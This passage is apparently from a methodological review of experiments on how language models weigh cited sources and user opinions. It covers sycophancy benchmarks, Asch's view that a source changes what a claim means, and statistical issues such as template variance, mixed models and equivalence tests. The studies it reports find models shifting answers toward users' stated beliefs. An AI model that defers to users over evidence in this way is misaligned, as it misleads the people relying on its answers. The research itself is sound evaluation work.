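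Establishing that a model knows a fact is hard, though, because one correct answer may be a guess. Even Ravikiran and Vohra's "easy" questions were just those the other three models had answered correctly, which is little evidence of how sure the fourth model was.

One can also argue that a model should keep its correct answers because its users want it to. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, matched to the population by age and sex. Each person read three principles for how a chatbot should treat outside sources, with an example of each, and rated them from 1 to 9. They also rated how breaking each principle would affect their trust in a chatbot and their use of it. The table gives the share of people whose ratings were above the midpoint.

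| Principle | Agreed | Would trust the chatbot less if it broke the principle | Would use it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an answer more for a more reliable source | 96% | 83% | 84% |
| Change an answer more when the claim is closer to the truth | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84% | 74% | 76% |

(The figures for source reliability come from the 144 people in the second of two rounds, because the researchers had found an inconsistency in the wording of the first round's example.)

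The survey supports the goals of these tests more than it supports any particular rule. Its example of keeping a correct answer was a chatbot that says New York State has 62 counties and is then shown a source that gives the number as 72. Respondents were told that 62 was correct. Anyone who knows that will want the chatbot to keep its answer, but the chatbot has only its own confidence and the source to go on. The example for the principle about moving toward the truth has the same problem, because it also gave the true answer.

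Only the principle about reliable sources covers how a chatbot should use information it might have. It can conflict with the principle about keeping correct answers, because a chatbot that gives more weight to reliable sources will give up some correct answers when those sources are wrong, as on 21 of the 100 questions above. The survey didn't ask people to choose between the two principles, so it doesn't show how many correct answers they would give up for more corrections.

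When Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to reason in a Bayesian way, weighting new evidence by the source's reliability, the models distinguished better between sources but also abandoned correct answers more often.

### Separating evidence from sycophancy

Research on agreement with users has faced the same difficulty for longer, because a user's opinion can also be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing three versions of a question. In each, a model reads a relevant piece of evidence and estimates how likely an outcome is, for example in a negotiation. The first version mentions nobody's opinion. The second adds that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen, and the third replaces that person with "I". The change in the model's estimate from the first version to the second measures the effect of an opinion in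 general, and the change from the second to the third measures the additional effect of the opinion being the user's.

Attributing the opinion to the user rather than to the named person added to the shift in all six models with reported changes. The smallest added effect, in Claude Haiku 4.5, was 0.069 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a probability from 50 to about 52 percent. The largest, in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, was 1.163, enough to move it from 50 to 76 percent. In GPT-4o mini, most of the total shift came from mentioning an opinion at all (0.323 of 0.398), while in the two small Llama models the named person's opinion had no positive effect and the user's had a large one.

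A source test could use the same comparison to separate the effect of an expert from the effect of mentioning any opinion, but it would still need a standard for how large the expert's effect should be. Atwell and colleagues propose one that requires no answer key. They ask the model for the probability of the outcome before it sees the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's estimate should be after seeing the evidence, given those probabilities. The model's error is the difference between that result and the estimate it actually gives.

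However, this calculation includes only the original evidence, not the opinion. Any response to the opinion, however reasonable, therefore counts as a move away from the ideal or, by luck, toward it. A test of expert testimony would have to include the expert's report in the calculation. The researcher could ask the model how likely the expert would be to say B if B were right and if B were wrong, then divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

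The method also tests only whether a model is consistent, so a model that rated an anonymous forum as 99 percent reliable, and updated accordingly, would pass. The models' estimates may also be too unstable to use as a standard. Even when the six models gave a single direct estimate with no opinion in the prompt, their typical error ranged from about 0.20 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Atwell and colleagues report, as one of the study's main findings, that the user's opinion increased error in cases where the model's estimate was already too high and the opinion raised it further. This finding is weaker than it looks, because raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. Across all cases, the opinion changed the error by between −0.03 and +0.06 with direct estimates, and it reduced the error in two of the six models.

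Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (*Pander Score*, 2026) instead try to remove the evidence from the user's message. They chose 349 claims about which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, wrote 32 prompts for each expressing varying degrees of belief, and discarded prompts that introduced new facts or arguments. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, with both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. Among current flagship models in ordinary conversation, it ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, when the user's belief rises from 50 to 90 percent, the model's rises from 50 to about 65 percent.

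This works for users because one more layperson's opinion on a widely discussed question is very weak evidence. It can't work for experts. A doctor's diagnosis is evidence even when the doctor gives no reasons, so a test can't remove the evidence without also removing the doctor.

Shapira and colleagues doubt that the two behaviours are separate. In one of their experiments, a professor and the user each endorsed a different wrong answer in the same prompt, and the researchers then swapped the answers. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, as expected if they treat both statements as evidence. Yet they followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a friend or someone else without credentials did. This agrees with the extra effect Atwell and colleagues found.

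Instructions that warned models only about agreeing with the user reduced that agreement, but also made the models less likely to accept answers from credible sources. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

The experiment that disabled weights supporting sycophancy, and so also made models less open to corrections, points the same way. The researchers had selected those weights, 1,000 in each of two open models, using only examples of deference to users, and the models did about as well on general tests without them. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third were the same. (Repeating the original selection with different examples gave 70 to 85 percent the same.)

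If a test shows only that a model followed a wrong source, developers therefore can't tell whether to correct the model. They also need to know how it responds when the source is right, and to judge how much trust each kind of source deserves. Shapira and colleagues make that judgement only in clear cases, such as a plainly false claim from a user or a reliable correction.

### When a new source changes the claim

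The Bayesian calculation assumes that the claim stays the same when its source changes. The psychologist Solomon Asch disputed this assumption in 1948, in *The Doctrine of Suggestion, Prestige and Imitation in Social Psychology*. Earlier experiments had shown that people agreed more with a statement when they respected its supposed author. Psychologists had concluded that the author's prestige made people think better of the statement without changing what it meant to them. Asch argued that readers used the author to work out what the statement meant.

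Asch's best-known example is Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". He asked students to explain the remark, telling some that it was by Jefferson and others that it was by Lenin. Students tended to take "rebellion" to mean political agitation or peaceful change when they thought the author was Jefferson, and revolution when they thought it was Lenin. Someone who agreed with the remark in the first sense and disagreed with it in the second was being consistent, because the two readings are different claims.

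Language models learn from text in which the same words mean different things in different sources. "This drug works" in a medical journal implies that patients in a trial did better on average. On a patients' forum, it may mean only that the writer felt better. A model could therefore be right to treat the sentence as true in the journal and as doubtful on the forum. In a factorial design, whether the claim is true would then depend on its source, even though the experimenter had set truth and source as separate factors.

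How much this matters depends on the claim. A claim about the boiling point of water leaves little room for reinterpretation, and so does "A subject expert chose option C", where the text of option C is fixed. The political statements that Germani and Spitale used leave much more room. When Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement 0 because a Chinese author would be expected to hold a different view, the rating may have reflected how well the statement fitted its author instead of whether the statement was right.

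A source can also change what the reader assumes about a claim's background without changing the claim's meaning. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this in surveys that describe a fictional situation and vary one detail. In a well-known type of survey, people are more willing to support an attack on a country described as a dictatorship than on one described as a democracy. The researchers found that respondents who read about a democracy also made different assumptions about details the text had not varied, such as the country's wealth and region, so the survey had not isolated the effect of democracy. An experiment has information equivalence when changing one attribute doesn't change what people believe about the others.

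*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows that changing one variable in a prompt can also change variables the prompt leaves unstated. For example, if a prompt raises the price of a product, the model may respond as if competing products also cost more. A source's name could likewise suggest when and where someone made a claim, or whether it is based on a study. Naming an anonymous forum as the source might even lead the model to respond as if it were being tested on misinformation.

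*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) takes a more relaxed view. It argues that human subjects also fill in missing details in ways that depend on the treatment, and that the effect of the changed prompt is still real, though it may not carry over to situations where the other details are different. This is a fair reply for a researcher who wants to know what happens when a prompt names a source, but it doesn't help establish that authority caused the change.

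### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A model might change its answer because it treats the source as evidence, follows whatever the prompt endorses, reads the claim differently, or assumes different background facts. These explanations predict different results, and researchers could test most of them with small changes to existing designs.

Experimenters can change the design by telling the model, in half of the prompts, that they chose the source's name at random and that the source never saw the question. A model that uses sources as evidence should then ignore the name, and it has no reason to reinterpret the claim or infer anything about its background. If the effect is the same size in both halves, the model is probably responding to the words of the endorsement.

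That conclusion requires evidence that the model understood the notice. Shapira and colleagues faced this problem when they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer. They asked the models who would see it, and added a second task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the answer. A source test could similarly offer points for betting on whether the named source is right. Once the model knows about the lottery, that bet should be worth no more to it than a guess.

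To test whether a model gives a source the right weight, a researcher could record the probability the model assigns to each option before any source is cited, then add a source and vary its stated reliability. With ten options and random errors, a source with 90 percent reliability should raise the log-odds of the option it names against each of the others by ln 81, or about 4.4, whatever the initial probabilities. A source with 50 percent reliability should raise them by 2.2. A model that follows any endorsement would shift by about the same amount for both. The answer doesn't have to change for the shift to be measured, so the test works for well-known facts as well as guesses, and for both true and false claims.

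Asch's explanation needs a different test. The researcher could ask the model to restate each claim in its own words under each source, remove any mention of the source, and have the model judge the restatements in new conversations. The researcher would also need to check the restatements for words such as "allegedly", which can convey the source's reputation without naming it. If the model still accepts the restatements of claims attributed to the encyclopedia more often than those attributed to the forum, the source has changed the meaning of the claim. The explanation also predicts a smaller source effect for precise claims than for vague ones that the model believes equally strongly.

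To check whether the source changes the model's background assumptions, researchers can use Dafoe and colleagues' method of asking about details that the source shouldn't affect, such as the date of the claim or the country it refers to. If the answers differ between sources, the prompt can state those details, though Gui and Toubia warn that the model may then give them too much weight. They also propose telling the model what the experiment varies, which restored plausible results in their studies of prices. But according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a model told about the experiment may respond differently than it otherwise would. Telling the model that sources are random carries the same risk, so the design also needs a version without that notice for comparison.

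## How far do the results carry beyond the claims, wordings and models tested?

AuthorityBench contains 110,282 claims but only 40 prompt templates and seven models. The large number of claims can make its results look more precise than they are. Their actual precision depends on whether a researcher wants to describe these prompts or predict results for other prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy on the questions in the test from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models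 can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The psychologist Herbert Clark raised the same problem in 1973, calling it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Experimenters were checking whether their results would hold for other people, but not whether they would hold for other words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests reported nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should, which is at least 50 percent of the time for a test with an intended error rate of 5 percent. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists still rarely treat their materials and tasks as samples, even when they clearly want to draw conclusions about other materials and tasks.

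### Why more claims can't replace more templates

Suppose a reliable source raises acceptance by 20 percentage points on average, but the effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who picks one template at random will typically miss the average by about 5 points. With T templates, the error shrinks to 5/√T, which is about 0.8 points for 40 templates. Adding claims doesn't reduce this error, because all the claims share the same templates.

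The claims add an error of their own. If the source effect varies between individual claims with a standard deviation of 50 points, and each of N claims appears in one template, the standard error is

√(5²/T + 50²/N)

A spread of 50 points is realistic, because a yes-or-no answer can only change by −100, 0 or 100 points. The last column of the table gives the chance that a 95 percent confidence interval contains the true average if an analyst calculates the interval from the claims alone.

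| Claims | Standard error, one template | Standard error, 40 templates | Chance that the interval is right, one template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 5.1 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 1.8 points | 45% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 points | 0.9 points | 15% |

A test with 1,000 claims and 40 templates is much more precise than one with 10,000 claims and one template. With one template, adding claims narrows the interval without bringing it closer to the right value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in real data, where ordinary 95 percent intervals became less reliable as the number of observations grew. In two applications that used language models as judges, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those that accounted for prompt phrasing and the choice of judge.

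*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that running the same prompts again measures only the randomness in a model's answers, not the effect of phrasing. It also warns that three phrasings are too few to estimate how much phrasing matters. If the effects of phrasing are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times an estimate based on three phrasings. With 20 phrasings, the range is about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate.

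In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, calling a wrong option correct instead of possible raised switching by 30.4 points on average. The 95 percent interval was 28.4 to 32.3 points when the researchers resampled only their 100 questions, and 20.7 to 42.0 when they also resampled their three sets of wordings. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the effects for the three sets (42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points) have a standard deviation of about 11, and a standard calculation from three such values gives an interval from about 2 to 58 points.

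A single paraphrase can change the results even more. In one comparison of 48 cases in Twi, a Ghanaian language, rewording the endorsement reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option from 70.8 to 4.2 percent.

AuthorityBench is better protected, but any one claim could appear in only 20 of its 40 templates. For a single subject, such as medicine, a standard deviation of 5 points across templates would leave a template error of about 1.1 points. A standard deviation that large is plausible for some of the models, since error rates differed by 4 to 17 points across the seven citation formats. Those ranges correspond to standard deviations of roughly 1.5 to 6 points, though part of this variation is chance.

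Khurana and colleagues leave this error out of their intervals because they treat every reply as independent. Including it would matter little for Llama's 22-point rise in errors on true claims, but more for DeepSeek's 3-point rise.

### Modelling claims and templates together

A mixed model is an equation that combines average effects with random variation between claims and between templates. For claim i in template t, the linear model from earlier becomes

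acceptance = μ + αC + βS + γCS + (uᵢ + vᵢS) + (wₜ + xₜS) + error

The first four terms are the same as before. The term uᵢ is how much more readily the model accepts claim i than other claims of the same veracity, and vᵢ is how much more strongly the source affects its acceptance of that claim. The terms wₜ and xₜ do the same for template t. Statisticians call u and w random intercepts, and v and x random slopes. The random effects are crossed because a claim can appear in several templates and a template can contain many claims. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, which applies such models to experiments on human reasoning, notes that older methods could handle only one random factor at a time.

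The template slope, x, protects against the mistake in the table. Leaving it out assumes that the source has the same effect in every template, so the interval again becomes too narrow. (S changes by two units between an unreliable and a reliable source, so a standard deviation of 5 points in the source effect is 2.5 points in x.) A fuller model would also let the effects of C and CS vary between templates.

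For yes-or-no answers, researchers usually apply the equation to the log-odds of acceptance, which makes it a generalized linear mixed model. Keller and colleagues demonstrate the method on results from 22 language models. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions.

With only two conditions, methods simpler than a mixed model can be enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model comparing two language models gives the same results as clustering and paired differences, two methods recommended by Miller. Both methods also work for comparing two sources.

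Clustering accounts for the similarity between answers to related prompts. If each claim appears in m prompts and the answers to any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary standard error of an acceptance rate is too small by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If 1,000 claims each appear in 40 templates and the correlation is 0.3, the factor is about 3.6, and the 40,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 3,150 independent ones. Miller found factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 in three real benchmarks. The usual remedy is to resample whole claims with all their prompts, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. This accounts for the repeated claims but not for the choice of templates.

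Paired differences use the fact that the same claims appear under both sources. Suppose a model accepts 60 percent of 400 claims with a reliable source and 50 percent with an unreliable one. Treating these as two separate groups gives a standard error of 3.5 points. If comparing the answers claim by claim shows that the reliable source changed 12 percent of them from rejection to acceptance and 2 percent the other way, the difference is still 10 points, but its standard error is √((0.14 − 0.10²)/400), or 1.8 points.

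Lowering the temperature to zero is a less reliable way to gain precision. Miller describes a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100 percent. At a temperature of zero, the model answers correctly whenever that chance is above 50 percent and wrongly otherwise, which triples the variance compared with using the probabilities. He recommends using the probabilities where possible and otherwise asking each question several times. In this example, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and further repetition can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds.

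### Does a journal's prestige really make no difference?

Khurana and colleagues conclude that a fabricated citation to a low-ranking journal influences models as much as one to *Nature*. They base this on each model's error rates, which differed by only 0.53 to 3.68 points across the four tiers of prestige, with no steady trend.

These spreads are about what chance would produce if prestige had no effect. If half of the 15,000 sampled prompts had fabricated citations, each tier had about 1,875 such prompts. At an error rate of 30 percent, chance would produce an average gap of 2.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest of four tiers, and a gap above 3.8 points about one time in 20.

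But a lack of statistical significance shows only that the data are compatible with no effect, and a modest real effect could produce the same spreads. The difference between any two tiers has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so a model with an observed difference of 1 point between the top and bottom tiers could have a true difference of nearly 4 points. That is larger than the 3.23-point rise in DeepSeek's errors on true claims, which the researchers count as a significant effect of fabricated citations.

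An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is negligible. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, such as 3 points in either direction. The test must then reject both a difference of 3 points or more and one of −3 points or less. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −3 and 3. The table applies this test to an observed difference of 1 point between two tiers.

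| | Standard error | 90% interval | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 15,000 prompts | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | Not established |
| All 220,564 prompts | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes |

In the second row, the difference is statistically significant but also too small to matter by the researcher's own standard. The case for ignoring prestige is therefore stronger for the three small models that answered every prompt than for the other four. (Both rows ignore repeated claims and variation between templates.)

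The researcher has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find one that the data satisfy. Awuni and colleagues tested whether firm endorsement had a different effect for wrong options than for correct ones, and found a difference of −1.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.5 to 1.4. They say this doesn't establish equivalence. The result would have established it if they had set a margin of 5 points in advance, but not a margin of 3.

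Even a successful equivalence test on AuthorityBench's error rates might miss an effect of prestige. The reported spreads seem to combine true and false claims. If a famous journal made a model accept more of both, the model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones, and these changes could cancel out. Ruling out deference to prestigious journals would require testing acceptance rates, or error rates for true and false claims separately.

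### Ordinary combinations of sources and claims

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In ordinary life, cues tend to occur together, and people learn to use those relationships. An experiment that makes cues independent can show how each one works, but it puts people in situations they would rarely meet. Brunswik's alternative, representative design, keeps the cues in their natural combinations.

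Balanced tests of source cues have the problem he described, because they make false claims from reliable sources as common as true ones. Researchers can partly correct for this by weighting the results for each combination of truth and source by how often it occurs outside the test. For example, the invented model accepts 95 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones from reliable sources, and 75 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones from unreliable sources. It is right 77.5 percent of the time in a balanced test. If 90 percent of claims were split equally between true claims from reliable sources and false claims from unreliable ones, and the rest were split equally between the other two combinations, it would be right 89.5 percent of the time.

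Weighting corrects how often each combination of claim and source occurs, but not which claims appear in it. An encyclopedia's errors are usually things like outdated population figures, whereas pairing claims with sources at random might credit it with a claim that no editor would print. A model could easily reject that claim and still accept the outdated figure, so its acceptance rate for false claims from reliable sources may not carry over to the errors those sources actually make.

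In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants with web search about 100 claims taken from fact-checking articles. Among the cited sources with a credibility rating, 71 to 86 percent were credible and only 0.7 to 2.3 percent were not, with the rest in between. In a design with two levels of source quality, half of the sources would be unreliable, a much larger share than these assistants cited. But users meet unreliable sources more often than these percentages suggest, because one reply can cite many sources. GPT-4o cited an average of 14 sources per conversation and GPT-5 cited 20, and about one in seven of their conversations included a disinformation site.

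### Conversations, retrieval and reasoning

Most of the experiments use a single prompt or one follow-up, which can miss effects that build up over a conversation. Awuni and colleagues also ran longer conversations in which three successive follow-ups, written in the same language as the question, promoted the same wrong option. They compared firm endorsements with weaker suggestions that asked the model to verify the answer. Each follow-up was worded differently, so they later tested each wording by itself. The table shows how many percentage points the firm endorsements added to the rate of choosing the wrong option.

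| | In the conversation | By itself |
|---|---|---|
| First follow-up | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Second follow-up | 36.7 | 31.3 |
| Third follow-up | 30.8 | 17.3 |

Most of the increase at the second follow-up came from that message's wording, but by the third, the earlier messages had nearly doubled the effect. When the researchers stopped endorsing the option and asked again with the earlier messages still visible, a difference of about 25 points remained.

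An assistant that searches the web also decides which pages to read and which to cite. Ashkinaze and colleagues left out this step and told the models directly what each outlet had said. When they presented the claim as a retrieved snippet to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, the outlet's reliability still had little effect. As they argue, better retrieval can't by itself correct a model that weighs its sources badly, but it can keep many bad sources from reaching the model. AuthorityBench's templates don't include hyperlinks or social media references, so they differ from what a web search assistant would normally read.

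Vykopal and colleagues' study can't fill this gap. They chose realistic questions but didn't assign sources at random. They also examined only the sources that assistants cited, not pages the assistants read and ignored. Their data can show how often bad sources appear in replies, but not how much a bad source changes an answer.

Many experiments also ask for an immediate answer, often a single letter. Reasoning first might help a model notice a false claim or an unreliable source, but the evidence so far is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures that Ashkinaze and colleagues used to assess how models respond to true and false claims. The models became more sensitive to source reliability when the researchers asked them to rate the source first or told them to weight new evidence by its source's reliability. Even after rating the sources, however, they responded only weakly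 to reliability.

In the study by Vykopal and colleagues, 85.8 percent of GPT-5's rated sources were credible in thinking mode and 69.8 percent otherwise. The overall figure was 71.4 percent, so only a small minority of the rated sources can have come from thinking mode. If the assistant switched modes automatically, the two modes may also have handled different questions.

### Which models the figures describe

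The main experiments cover different generations of models, and some test only wrong claims.

| Experiment | Models | Both true and false claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o mini | No |
| Khurana and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | Yes |
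| Kumar and Chopra | Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Ravikiran and Vohra | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-32B | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Several, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 | Yes |

AuthorityBench's two proprietary models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, are among their developers' smaller models. Khurana and colleagues say that the most capable models they tested weren't the most robust, and suggest testing larger ones. Their results can't separate the effect of size from other differences between models. The closest comparison is between the two Gemma models. Fabricated citations raised errors on true claims almost three times as much in the larger one as in the smaller one, but the larger one also belongs to a newer generation.

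The effects vary too much between models to predict the result for a new one. Across AuthorityBench's seven models, fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 11.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8.0. If the next model were a random draw from the same population, a 95 percent prediction interval for the change in its error rate would run from about −10 to 32 points. But new models aren't random draws, and a new training method could put the next one outside that range.
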